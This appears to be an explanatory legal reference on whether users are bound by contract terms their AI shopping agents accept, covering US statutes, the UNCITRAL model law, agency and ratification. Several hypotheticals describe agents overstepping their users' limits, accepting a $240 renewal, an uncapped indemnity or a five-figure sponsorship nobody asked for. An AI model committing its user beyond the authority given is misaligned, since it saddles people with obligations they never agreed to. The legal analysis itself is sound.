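# When AI Agents Should Refuse to Bind Their Users to Unforeseeable Obligations

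## How software comes to accept contracts, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as browsing, buying or negotiating. Many of those actions involve a contract. Almost every outside platform that an agent might use has terms of service, according to *Building Responsible AI Agents*, a guide for developers by the law firm Fenwick. An agent that opens an account or places an order will usually be asked to agree to them. Agreeing can create duties that last well beyond the purchase, such as paying again next year or covering another company's legal costs. Some of these duties have a known price, but others have no limit that anyone could work out at the time of agreement. Lawyers and AI developers disagree about whether users owe whatever their agents agreed to, and about when an agent should have stopped instead of agreeing.

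Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, describes four levels of delegation to AI agents. At the first, the agent fills a cart or drafts a form, and a person gives final approval. At the second, it handles routine, low-stakes tasks by itself, such as renewing a subscription, within a spending cap or a list of approved services. At the third, it books, buys and sometimes signs on the user's behalf, with a permission that outsiders can verify. At the fourth, it runs a chain of actions, from comparing offers to paying and forwarding the invoice.

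Online stores differ in whether they let agents place orders. On 28 September 2026 Shopify, whose software runs the checkout of many online stores, began to let agents inside a shopper's browser place an order once the shopper agrees. Until then, these agents could search a store and fill a cart but not complete the purchase, as McSaveney reports in *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (2026). Store owners did not have to turn this feature on. Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

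### One purchase, step by step

Later sections will reuse this invented example. A user who needs to caption a video asks an agent to find software for one weekend, with a limit of $40. The agent finds a site that charges $29 for a month. The checkout page links to terms that add four conditions. The plan renews as a $240 annual plan unless the customer cancels. The seller may change the terms by giving notice. The customer gives an indemnity, a promise to cover the seller's losses from anything the customer uploads, with no upper limit. Disputes go to individual arbitration, where a private arbitrator instead of a court decides each customer's claim separately, and customers cannot bring a class action.

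The user's instruction clearly covers purpose, time and money, but nothing else. The user may also have no further part in the transaction. Patel (2026) points out in *Contracting By Agent* that a user may authorise an agent days or weeks ahead, the software may pick the merchant later, and the user may never see the final checkout page.

The agent may then compare prices and features across a dozen sites, and when it picks one, it also picks a set of legal terms. Patel gives the example of an agent told to book a flight within company policy. Refund rights and arbitration clauses vary with the carrier and the booking channel, so the agent's choice of flight also determines those terms.

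At checkout, an agent may read the same web page a person would, or it may receive the order as structured data. Shopify's *Checkout MCP*, a developer guide to a structured channel, includes a sample order for two cotton sweaters. The record lists the price of each sweater, $5 for shipping, $14.66 in tax and a total of $197.66, but it gives only a web address for the terms of service. When the sample buyer updates the order, the record gains separate yes-or-no fields for marketing emails, text messages, analytics and the sale of personal data, but none for an indemnity or an arbitration clause. An agent can therefore check the total against a budget without opening the terms, but it would have to follow the link and read them to find an indemnity.

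The shared standard behind that channel keeps a person in the loop by default. UCP's *Checkout Capability*, part of a common technical language for agent purchases, lets the agent prepare the order but requires it to hand the order to a fixed, trusted screen, where the user reviews the details and places it. An optional extension, which relies on recorded mandates from the user, removes that requirement. The user at that screen sees the terms as a link, as an ordinary shopper does. Sellers can also require the buyer to review an order, and the standard's example is one above $500. A $29 subscription would not trigger a review based on price, whatever its terms contained. For some warnings, such as allergens and energy labels, the platform must show the text next to the item and cannot hide it. A seller could perhaps flag an automatic renewal in the same way, but the seller decides whether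 to do so.

The next step is the click, which on Shopify's channel is a single command that submits the payment and places the order. The payment may have tight limits. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a token that lets a seller charge the user's card without seeing the card number. The agent ties the token to one seller, a maximum amount and an expiry date, and can revoke it at any time. The listed limits cover money, time and payee, but not the terms of the contract.

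So a budget is not permission to accept every term. The user's $40 limit sets how much the agent may spend, but not what it may promise. A token with a $29 ceiling would not pay the $240 renewal, but the ceiling only restricts what the seller can collect through that token. If the contract created a debt, the debt remains. Patel makes the same distinction, noting that an authorised payment may show that the card network recognised the transaction without showing that the user assented to all the terms around it. *Acting with AI* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to arrange meetings and speaking opportunities at Davos, and the agent agrees to pay for a sponsorship. The paper argues that such a general request should not authorise a five-figure commitment. The captioning agent kept within its $40 limit, but it too made promises that its user never mentioned.

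A month later, the seller charges $240, or tries to. Or a record label complains to the captioning company about a song in the uploaded video, and the company sends the user its legal bill under the indemnity. Patel expects the hard cases to be about this ordinary. In one of his examples, which is close to the captioning plan, a household agent buys an equivalent replacement product, and the merchant's terms turn the purchase into a recurring subscription.

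### Offer, acceptance and authority

The user owes none of this unless a contract exists. A contract forms when one side makes an offer and the other accepts it. In common-law countries such as the US and the UK, each side must normally also give or promise something in return. Courts judge acceptance by outward signs, such as a signature or a click, and mostly disregard what the person privately thought, so people can be bound by terms they never read.

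Online sellers collect that outward sign in two main ways. With clickwrap, the customer ticks a box or presses a button, while with browsewrap, the seller treats continued use of the site as agreement. Cripps' *Artificial acceptance*, a UK law firm guide, explains that either can bind a customer who has not read or understood the terms, provided the seller brought them sufficiently to the customer's attention beforehand. National Law Review's *From Click to Contract* (2026), a survey of recent decisions, describes a similar US rule that requires reasonably conspicuous notice and an action that clearly shows assent.

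A small action can be enough to accept a contract. In Trimble v Entrata, a federal appeals case of August 2026, tenants who paid rent through a portal had to tick a box agreeing to linked terms. They did not have to open the link or scroll through the text, as Goldman recounts in *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*. The tenants did not dispute that ticking the box formed an agreement, but challenged the agreement on another ground. Two days later, in Skaggs v X.ai, the terms for the Grok chatbot failed on contract formation, so sellers cannot assume that their online terms will form a contract.

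Terms like these are almost always standard forms, the same for every customer. Lawyers call a take-it-or-leave-it form an adhesion contract. Using one spares both sides from haggling over a $29 sale. But it also means that an agent that notices the indemnity usually cannot strike it out, so it must accept the terms, look elsewhere or go back to the user.

Fenwick observes that all these rules developed around people making deliberate choices at a screen. When an agent acts for the user, the acceptance might be the user's first instruction, a standing setting, a "yes" typed in the chat, the automated click or the payment. In Patel's view, none of these automatically proves assent to the full set of terms. National Law Review's *Agentic AI Commerce* (2026) lists whether a site's terms bind a user who never saw them as an unsettled issue for retailers.

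Part of the answer may lie in the law of agency, where an agent is someone who deals with outsiders on behalf of another person, the principal. In the captioning example, the user is the principal and the seller is the counterparty, the other side of the contract. Authority is the power to bind the principal. Actual authority rests on what the agent reasonably believes the principal has allowed, and apparent authority on what the principal's conduct led the counterparty reasonably to believe. These rules do not apply to a program just because it is called an agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that the computer scientist's idea of an agent matches only some of the law's conceptions of agency. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can confirm that an agent had access to a system but cannot establish under what legal authority it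 acted.

Capacity, a separate matter, is the legal ability to make a binding contract. Minors and some impaired adults lack it in part. An AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot be a party to the contract, and the relevant capacity is the user's. If the person who wanted captions is fifteen, the limits on a minor's capacity still apply when software makes the purchase.

### Telling an open-ended obligation from an ordinary one

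Most contracts carry some uncertainty, and an agent that refused all of it could buy very little. The problem is open-ended obligations, which are duties whose size, content or length has no foreseeable limit when the contract is made. Four questions help identify them: whether the amount is capped, whether the other side can change the content later, whether the user can leave, and whether the duty outlasts the task. This test is this reference's own working tool and has no legal force. Applied to the captioning terms, it gives the following answers.

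| Term | Does the amount have a cap? | Can the seller change it later? | Can the user leave? | Does it outlast the weekend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | Yes, $240 a year as written | Yes, if the notice clause covers price | Yes, by cancelling in time | Yes |
| Change by notice | No | Yes, that is its purpose | Only if cancelling also stops the new terms | Yes, while the plan runs |
| Indemnity | No | Yes, by notice | Probably not for files already uploaded | Yes |
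| Individual arbitration | It sets no sum | Yes, by notice | Not for disputes about the weekend | Yes |

One bad answer does not make a term open-ended. Every term in the table outlasts the weekend, but that matters little for the renewal as long as the price stays fixed and the user can cancel. The risk can then be calculated. The most the user can lose through the first renewal is $29 plus $240, or $269. If users forget to cancel one time in four, the plan costs $89 on average. It stays within the $40 budget on average only if the chance of forgetting is below about 5%. An agent can do this arithmetic at the checkout and tell the user the result in one sentence. Being able to calculate the risk does not mean the user has agreed to it, since $269 is far above the limit.

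The same calculation does not work for the indemnity. Its expected cost is the chance of a claim multiplied by the size of the claim, and the size has no maximum. For home videos, the chance is probably tiny, and most customers will never hear of the clause again. But the agent does not know what the user will upload or who might object to it, and it cannot give the user a true upper bound on the cost.

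One term can also change the effect of another. The renewal is listed at $240, but under the clause on changes by notice it may cost whatever the seller announces next spring. The user's protection is then the right to leave, which helps only if a person reads the notice, and the notice will go to whatever contact address the agent entered at checkout. The arbitration clause costs nothing at the time of purchase, but it determines how the user could contest all the other terms.

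### The competing views

On one view, users are bound by whatever their software accepts, because the law attributes the program's acts to the person who used it. Under agency law, however, an agent binds the user only within the authority that the user gave it or appeared to give it. Others would treat the acceptance as valid but refuse to enforce terms that are unfair or that no customer would expect, whether a person or a program accepted them. AI developers have also written rules under which the model should stop and ask the user before a consequential step.

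These views differ on whether agents can judge contract terms well enough to know when to ask, and whether people really check when asked. They also differ on what counts as a good record of what the user allowed and what the agent accepted, and on whether the user, the counterparty or the provider that built the agent should bear the loss when an agent accepts too much. They lead to different lists of the obligations that an agent should accept, ask about or refuse, including the four behind the link on the captioning site.

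## The view that users are bound by whatever their software accepts

The simplest view is that people are as bound by unread terms their AI agent accepts as by unread terms they accept themselves. It treats the agent as a tool, like a browser or a fax machine, and what someone does with a tool as that person's own act. Lawyers use the term "attribution" for treating a program's output as the act of a particular person. If the captioning purchase is attributed to the user, the user owes the $240 renewal and is bound by the uncapped indemnity, unless some other rule of law prevents this.

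Much of the argument for this view concerns what the seller can know. The captioning site receives an order, a payment token and an acceptance of its terms, but it cannot see the chat in which the user asked for one weekend at no more than $40. If that private instruction determined whether a contract existed, the seller would have to question the user before each sale or refuse to deal with agents.

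Doubt about whether the contract is binding would also let users keep good deals and cancel bad ones. Suppose an agent books a non-refundable hotel room for $200, and a week later the same room costs $120. If the user could cancel because no human had read the terms, they could rebook and save $80 at the hotel's expense. If the price had risen instead, the user would have kept the original booking. The hotel would probably raise its prices to cover these losses, including for guests who book without an agent.

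The user also brought the agent into the transaction and benefits from it. The user can cap its spending, ask to see each order first, or stop using it. The seller can do none of these things, which is a good reason to favour the seller when one of the two has to bear an unexpected loss. But this argument leaves out the provider, which has more control over the agent than either.

### What the American statutes provide

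The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws that takes effect where a state enacts it. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have enacted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer.

Section 2(6) defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". Both an AI shopping agent and the seller's checkout fit this definition. In their official comment, the drafters call such a program a tool and reason that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. They add that artificial intelligence might produce programs able to act "autonomously,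 and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition to recognise the new abilities. They do not say whether this should make users more or less responsible.

Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which the other side may prove in any manner. The comment counts the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own, and gives the example of a computer programmed to order goods when it receives certain inventory data. The effect of the record or signature is determined separately, from the context, the surrounding circumstances and any agreement between the parties. A court could therefore find that the captioning click was the user's and still ask what the user had agreed to.

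Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed "the resulting terms and agreements". The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, the version in force in that state, repeats the wording. The rule covers the captioning purchase, where the seller's checkout and the user's agent are the two electronic agents. According to the comment, the objection that nobody intended the contract fails because the intention lies in the programming and use of the machine. But the section leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law.

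How far these provisions go is debatable, but a narrow reading fits the text of the Uniform Act better. On that reading, users cannot escape a contract by arguing that no human was involved, but they keep their other defences, such as that the seller hid the terms. The Act's preface plainly supports the tool view when it states that the actions of machines "will bind the user of the machine" whether or not a human reviewed the transaction. But it also leaves attribution to law outside the Act and states that the Act is not a general contracting statute.

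The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is more limited. Under the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract "solely because" an electronic agent took part in forming it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not define that phrase. Another clause preserves all existing rights and duties apart from requirements of paper, writing and signature. A seller therefore could not bind the captioning user by relying on E-SIGN alone, because the seller would first have to show attribution under some other law. A state that enacts the Uniform Act may displace the general federal rules, so the federal clause probably matters most in New York.

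### The international model law

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model rules for international trade, approved a Model Law on Automated Contracting, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to states that December. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide to each article. Unlike the American statutes, the Model Law was written with current AI in mind. It expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, which can give different outputs for the same input.

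Article 7 attributes automated actions by any procedure the parties have agreed on, including one in the rules of a platform that both have joined. Without such a procedure, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny attribution. To identify the user in a doubtful case, the guide lists factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the captioning purchase, nearly all of these point to the person who wanted captions, though control points partly to the provider. The guide accepts that people now use systems that they don't run and can barely reprogram, but it leaves any claim against the provider to other law.

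UNCITRAL's meaning of attribution is too narrow to support the tool view. Attribution under article 7 only links an output to a person rather than to the system itself. Liability is a separate question, and according to the guide, the article does not displace agency law.

Article 8, which countries may leave out, deals with surprises. It starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of its output, and then makes an exception. The other party may not rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

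- the party to which the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it; and
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The exception covers systems that worked as designed as well as systems that broke down. During the drafting, delegates described an action as unexpected if the party, had it known of the action, would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms. The remedy can be partial, so a court could uphold the sale but prevent the seller from relying on a particular term.

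Suppose the captioning agent had bought 500 subscriptions for one video. The user could not reasonably have expected that, and a seller who saw the order would have good reason to suspect an error. The indemnity is a harder case than the mistaken order. The seller may well know that few customers expect it, but every one of its contracts contains the same clause, and a court might hold that a reasonable user expects standard terms to include something similar. Article 8 also applies "unless otherwise agreed by the parties", so a seller could add a sentence excluding it, and the agent might accept that sentence along with the rest.

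A model law is a template with no force until a country enacts it, and there is little sign that any country has enacted this one. In its report on 2025, UNCITRAL (2026) listed six enactments of its model laws that year, all based on older texts on electronic commerce, transferable records and insolvency. UNCITRAL's September 2026 status overview (UNCITRAL, 2026) has no column for the automated contracting law, so it doesn't show whether any country has enacted it. By comparison, UNCITRAL reports that 88 states have legislation based on or influenced by its 1996 model law on electronic commerce.

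The 2024 text may also reach national law through the Commonwealth, an association of mostly former British territories, which adopted its own model law on digital trade in September 2025. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* says the law is meant to help member states adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, and CILJ, a law journal, lists automated contracting among the subjects the law covers. Canada belongs to the Commonwealth, but it has adopted none of UNCITRAL's model laws on electronic commerce since the first.

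### Two disputes over automated decisions

Courts have had few chances to test this view. The most detailed judgment is Quoine v B2C2, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it through a program that kept the market supplied with offers. B2C2 traded there with its own program. In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine cut its program off from outside price data, and the program stopped placing new orders. With few offers left, the exchange's software flagged some customers who had traded with borrowed funds as having too little collateral, and it began to close their positions by buying ether at the best price available. The only sizeable offers left were B2C2's, so the customers paid about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the going rate of about 0.04.

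Quoine reversed the 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The exchange's terms made completed orders irreversible, but Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake, since nobody would knowingly have paid such a price. Under Singapore law, that argument could succeed only if B2C2 had known of the mistake. No human at B2C2 knew of the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

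The court held, by a majority of four to one, that the relevant knowledge was that of the person who wrote B2C2's program, from the time of programming until the trades, because the programs were deterministic and did only what they had been written to do. The programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for when market data ran short. The majority found that the programmer had not foreseen that such an offer would attract only mistaken buyers, and had not set out to exploit them. It also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades. Quoine was therefore liable for breach of contract, although it defeated a separate claim that it had held the bitcoin on trust. Lord Mance dissented. He thought the court should ask how a reasonable trader would have reacted on learning of the trades, and that such a trader would have seen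 at once that something had gone badly wrong.

Moffatt v Air Canada (2024) was a much smaller dispute. After a death in the family, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. This contradicted a page the chatbot linked to, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything there. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

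Both decisions reject the idea that nobody is responsible for a program's output, but neither decides the captioning case. Quoine concerned two professional traders whose programs followed fixed rules. Moffatt was a claim for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract. Other courts also need not follow its decision. The airline had written the correct policy and could have tested the chatbot against it. A consumer who uses an AI agent has put the software to work, as Air Canada did, but is closer to the passenger in having little means of checking it.

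### Software that interprets a vague goal

The examples in the American comments show what kind of software the drafters had in mind. In one, a car maker's computer orders parts when stock data falls within preset limits, and the supplier's computer confirms the order. The car maker knows the part and the supplier and has chosen the conditions for an order. People have probably also settled the contract terms between the two firms in advance. So the comment is accurate when it finds the car maker's intention in "the programing and use of the machine".

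The captioning user did no programming. They typed a sentence, and the agent turned it into a choice of seller, plan and legal terms. A different run of the same agent might have picked a site with no indemnity. The user plainly intended to use the agent and to buy captions, but it is harder to find that they intended to insure a software company against lawsuits. The test in Quoine does not help much. The people who trained the underlying model never thought about captioning sites, so a court would learn almost nothing about this purchase from what they knew. The trial judge in Quoine recognised this limit and left to later cases the law on programs that could be said to have a mind of their own.

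Defenders of the tool view can reasonably reply that a user who visited the same site by hand would almost certainly have ticked the box without reading the terms, and would owe the same indemnity. Someone who picks an unpredictable tool also knows, or could find out, that it is unpredictable. Defenders therefore see no reason why a shopper should be better off for having sent software.

The reply works if the two shoppers had the same opportunity to read the terms. Unread terms bind only a customer who had notice of them. In the Uniform Act's example, a visitor who clicks "I agree" is bound after "having the ability to see the conditions on use". The captioning user never saw the page. The agent did, but the statutes attribute a program's actions to its user without also treating the user as knowing what the program could have read. Agency law often does treat a human agent's knowledge as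 the principal's. A seller who needs that rule is no longer treating the software as a mere tool, and would have some trouble objecting when the user raises agency law's limits on authority.

The tool view is strongest for the part of the bargain the user asked for. If a user asks for a month of captions and the agent buys it for $29, the user should pay. For terms that no human on the buying side chose or saw, the view depends on treating the agent's opportunity to read them as the user's own, and the statutes do not settle whether that is correct.

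### The escape for errors

Even on the tool view, the law allows for accidents. Section 10 of the Uniform Act applies when a change or error in an electronic record occurs in transmission between the parties. If they had agreed on a security procedure and only one side followed it, that side may avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. An individual dealing with a machine may also undo their own error if the machine gave them no chance to prevent or correct it, provided that they give prompt notice, return or destroy what they received as instructed, and have not benefited from it. A seller cannot exclude this right to undo an error in its terms.

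The comment limits the second rule to errors by human beings. An error by an electronic agent is a system error, which the general law of mistake usually governs. For that law, the comments refer to the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. Under the Restatement, a party who alone was mistaken can avoid the contract only if it shows that it held a false belief about a basic assumption of the contract, that the mistake made the deal materially worse for it, and that it did not bear the risk of the mistake. It must also show either that enforcement would be unconscionable, or that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

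The results differ according to what went wrong at the captioning checkout.

| What went wrong | Section 10's rule for individuals | General law of mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The user, ordering by hand, types 10 subscriptions instead of 1, and the site has no review page | Applies, if the user acts promptly and has not used the service | Also available, but harder to prove |
| The user asks for 1 subscription and the agent orders 10 | Does not apply, because the error is the agent's | Possible, especially if the order looked odd to the seller |
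| The agent compares prices, ignores the indemnity and accepts it | Does not apply | Unlikely to help |

The last row matters most here. The agent sent the acceptance it meant to send, so nothing changed in transmission. The user had never thought about the indemnity, and so had no false belief about it. Under the Restatement, a party also bears the risk of a mistake if it knew its knowledge was limited and went ahead anyway. A seller would argue that this describes anyone who lets software accept terms unread. By Sunday the user has also captioned the video, so they can no longer claim to have had no benefit.

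An agent built to find the cheapest plan is working as designed when it accepts a bad term on a cheap plan. Neither section 10 nor the law of mistake was made for that case. The optional article 8 of the UNCITRAL law fits better because it covers systems that worked as designed, but it applies only if the seller knew, or had reason to know, that the user did not expect the result.

### Law reform since 2025

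Reformers in Europe have begun to treat consumers and businesses separately. In 2025 the European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legislation but cannot enact it, adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. Its next project, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), is a set of clauses that companies could put in their own agreements, though the institute had not approved the May 2026 draft. Such clauses could supply the agreed procedure that article 7 of the UNCITRAL law gives priority to. They suit two companies whose systems trade every day, but would do little for someone buying captions once.

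In its July 2025 discussion paper, *AI and the Law*, the Law Commission of England and Wales asked who should be responsible for systems that act with some autonomy. It raised the possibility of giving some of them legal personality but proposed no reform. Legal personality would end the tool view, since the agent could then be a party in its own right, although a seller would gain little from an agent with no money to pay its debts. At its July 2026 session, UNCITRAL decided on future work in areas that included automated contracting. In the United States, state courts will still have to apply wording from 1999 to AI agents.

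### Refusal as a product choice

If the tool view is right, the law of attribution will not stop an agent from accepting an uncapped indemnity. Its developer can make it refuse such terms, ask about them or accept them silently, and if it accepts them silently, the user is bound like any other customer. If the user had written "never agree to cover anyone's legal costs" and the agent agreed anyway, a seller who didn't know about the instruction could still enforce the clause. The instruction would be treated as a software setting with no effect on the seller, whereas under agency law, a court would consider whether it limited the agent's authority.

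The Uniform Act uses liability to encourage businesses with automated checkouts to add a confirmation screen. A business without one may lose the sale when a customer makes a mistake. These rules give the maker of the buyer's agent no similar incentive to design a safer agent, because the maker is not a party to the sale and the rules attribute the agent's actions to the user.

Commercial pressure may work against refusal. A user notices at once when an agent fails to get the captions, while claims under the indemnity are rare and may arrive a year later. A provider that competes on how many errands its agent completes would have reason to let it accept the indemnity. Companies that buy agents for their staff can bargain for stricter settings, and some surely will. A consumer has to find out before the first purchase whether the product has such a setting and whether it is on.

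## The view that an agent binds the user only within its authority

Agency law gives weight to the user's instruction, which the tool view treats as a private setting. An assistant given $40 to buy captioning software ordinarily cannot commit the employer to anything the employer did not allow. To hold the employer to more, the seller has to show that the employer's own conduct suggested the assistant had more authority. If courts treated AI agents the same way, the user would owe the $29. Whether the renewal and the indemnity also bound the user would depend on what the user permitted and what the seller could reasonably believe.

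The main American account of these rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that courts often follow although no legislature has enacted it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. A program cannot agree to anything in that sense, but courts have applied the rules to people who signed papers they had not read, much as a shopping agent might accept terms, so it helps to work out the answers for a human assistant first.

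### What the user's request allows

Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal has allowed, so the principal does not have to spell out every step. Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. An agent told to drive a package across the country may therefore buy petrol at the principal's expense.

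*AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of someone who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. the next day for at most $100. The agent may reasonably choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service if the post has been unreliable. If the agent spends $150, it has probably exceeded its authority and must pay the extra $50 itself.

The captioning renewal resembles the $150 delivery, since a $240 annual plan exceeds the user's limits on both money and time. A careful agent might still buy the month and cancel the renewal immediately, so that the user would never owe the $240. The indemnity is a harder case because the user gave no instruction about it. The seller would argue that nobody can buy from the site without accepting its terms, so accepting them was incidental to the purchase.

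*Ping v. Beverly Enterprises*, a Supreme Court of Kentucky opinion by Justice Abramson (2012), shows how far that argument goes. Alma Duncan had given her daughter, Donna Ping, a power of attorney, a document that authorises one person to act for another. It covered "any, all, and every act" that Duncan could do herself, though its specific clauses dealt only with property, money and medical care. After Duncan had a stroke, Ping moved her into a nursing home. The admissions director showed Ping where to sign a stack of papers, and she signed them all without reading them. One was an arbitration agreement, marked as optional for admission. Duncan died about six months later. Her estate sued for negligence, and the home asked the court to send the claim to arbitration.

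The court held that Ping had no authority to sign that agreement. It read the general words to cover only what the financial and medical powers required. It also relied on a comment to section 2.02 about acts whose legal consequences are "significant and separate" from the transaction the principal ordered, such as granting a creditor a claim over the principal's property or signing a paper that concedes a court judgment in advance. Before doing such an act, a reasonable agent would consider whether someone in the principal's position would likely expect it. Open Casebook applies the same idea to an agent hired to buy first-edition gaming books. The seller, who bullied the buyer at school, adds a clause that sends any claims about the bullying to arbitration, which the agent's authority to buy books does not cover.

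The captioning indemnity is certainly significant, since it has no upper limit and the purchase costs $29. It is less clearly separate, because it covers claims about files the user uploads, and uploading files is how the service works. The seller could also cite Abramson, which noted that courts in other states had upheld arbitration agreements signed by a patient's agent when the home made them a condition of admission. Every term on the captioning site is likewise a condition of the sale.

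But the captioning user had alternatives that the family of a stroke patient may not have. The agent compared a dozen sites, and if one of them offered similar captions without an uncapped indemnity, the agent did not need to accept one to meet the user's objective. This would matter even more under a draft article by UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that works on uniform private law, which refers only to acts "necessary in the circumstances" and leaves out incidental ones. The request to buy captioning software therefore probably implied power to accept ordinary terms, perhaps including arbitration of disputes about the captions, but probably not unlimited liability. A court could disagree, on the ground that anyone who buys software online should expect an indemnity.

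The Kentucky decision also bears on the complaint that people who delegate should not be better off than people who click for themselves. If Duncan had been well and had signed the stack of papers without reading it, the arbitration agreement would very likely have bound her, but it did not bind her when her daughter signed the papers unread. Someone who lets another person act for them agrees to only some of the things that person might do, and courts recognized this long before people delegated shopping to software.

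### What the seller could reasonably believe

The seller never saw the $40 limit. Agency law protects such sellers through apparent authority if they reasonably believe the agent has authority and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. Singapore Law Watch describes the same distinction in Singapore law, where apparent authority is not real authority but can still bind the principal.

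The captioning user's only dealing with the seller was to let software complete a checkout with their name, email address and payment token. That probably suggests to the seller that the software is authorized to buy on ordinary terms, and automatic renewal is an ordinary subscription term. So the private limit may protect the user less than it first appears to. However, a payment token capped at $29 gives the seller some reason to doubt that the user has approved a further $240, which could weaken the seller's case.

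A seller cannot rely on an agent's word that it has authority. In a nursing-home case published by California Courts, a resident's adult children had signed agreements describing themselves as authorised to do so. The appeal court held that the home could not prove their authority from their own claims alone. The Colorado Bar Association's *Fresquez v. Trinidad Inn* summarises a similar case, in which nothing the resident said or did suggested that she knew of the arbitration agreement. A captioning site could therefore gain little by making agents tick a box marked "I am authorised to accept these terms". A clause stating that customers are bound by whatever their agents accept would add equally little, because it binds the user only if the agent had authority to accept it.

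Showing a seller the limits of an agent's authority restricts what the seller can reasonably believe the agent may do. The nursing home in Kentucky had seen Duncan's power of attorney, and the court held that the home could not reasonably read more authority into it than it gave. A digital record of the user's permission might have the same effect at a checkout.

Some agents click through a website in an ordinary browser, so the seller assumes that a person is clicking and has no belief about an agent's authority. The closest rule is estoppel, which stops people from denying a state of affairs that they led others to rely on. Under section 2.05 of the Restatement, a person who carelessly causes the belief that a deal is on their account may be liable to someone who justifiably changes position because of it. The change has to involve something like spending money or doing work. Abramson found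 that the nursing home had lost only its bargain to arbitrate, which was not enough. A captioning company that has processed a video could show a small change of this kind, which would support a claim for the price of the captions much better than a claim under the indemnity. The seller would probably do better to rely on the statutes that attribute a program's clicks to its user.

### Whether keeping the software approves its terms

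A user can also approve, or ratify, an unauthorised act afterwards, which makes the contract binding as though the agent had held authority from the start. DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, writes in *Ratification* that to ratify an act, the principal must know all the material facts. An open-ended approval that does not identify the act has no effect. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction for federal courts in the western US, also titled *Ratification*, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events".

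DeMott illustrates the rule with a Colorado case, Siener v. Zeff. A lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court would not find ratification without more facts, because nothing the client had signed described the payment as approval of the settlement.

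Suppose the captioning user downloads the finished video on Sunday and keeps using the software for the rest of the month. Keeping a benefit can imply approval of the act that produced it. But the user knows only that the captions cost $29 and has never heard of the indemnity, so keeping the software does not ratify it. The agent's knowledge of the terms should not count as the user's. If it did, keeping the benefit of any unauthorised acceptance would ratify it, even when the user knew nothing about the terms.

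The answer changes once the user learns of the indemnity. If the seller's receipt mentions it in a plain sentence and the user keeps uploading videos, a court could easily find that the user approved it. A receipt that only links to the terms is weaker evidence, though the seller would argue that a user who chose not to look took the risk. Legal systems also differ in how readily they treat silence as approval. DeMott describes South African law as perhaps the most protective, because a court there finds ratification only if the principal's conduct has no other reasonable interpretation.

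Most legal systems do not let a principal ratify only the attractive parts of a deal, since the other side would then be held to a contract it never made, though Dutch law allows it in some cases. A user who knows about the indemnity therefore usually cannot ratify the subscription and reject that clause. Even a user who ratifies nothing may be unable to escape the indemnity and keep the subscription. The Kentucky court could refuse to enforce the nursing home's arbitration agreement and leave the admission alone because the agreement was a separate document. The captioning indemnity is one clause in a single form, and Open Casebook concludes in the book-buying example that the whole contract is unenforceable against the buyer. A user who escaped the captioning contract this way would probably still owe a fair price for captions already used, under separate rules against unjust enrichment.

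The power to ratify can be unfair to sellers. DeMott compares it to an option, because the principal can wait to see how prices move before deciding. Hence the worry that users will keep good hotel bookings and cancel bad ones. American law reduces this advantage by letting the other side withdraw before the principal ratifies, while English law does not. German law lets the other side demand an answer and treats two weeks of silence as a refusal. The option exists only where the agent exceeded its authority, so a user who asked for a non-refundable hotel room and got one has to pay for it even if the price later falls.

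### What the agent owes the user

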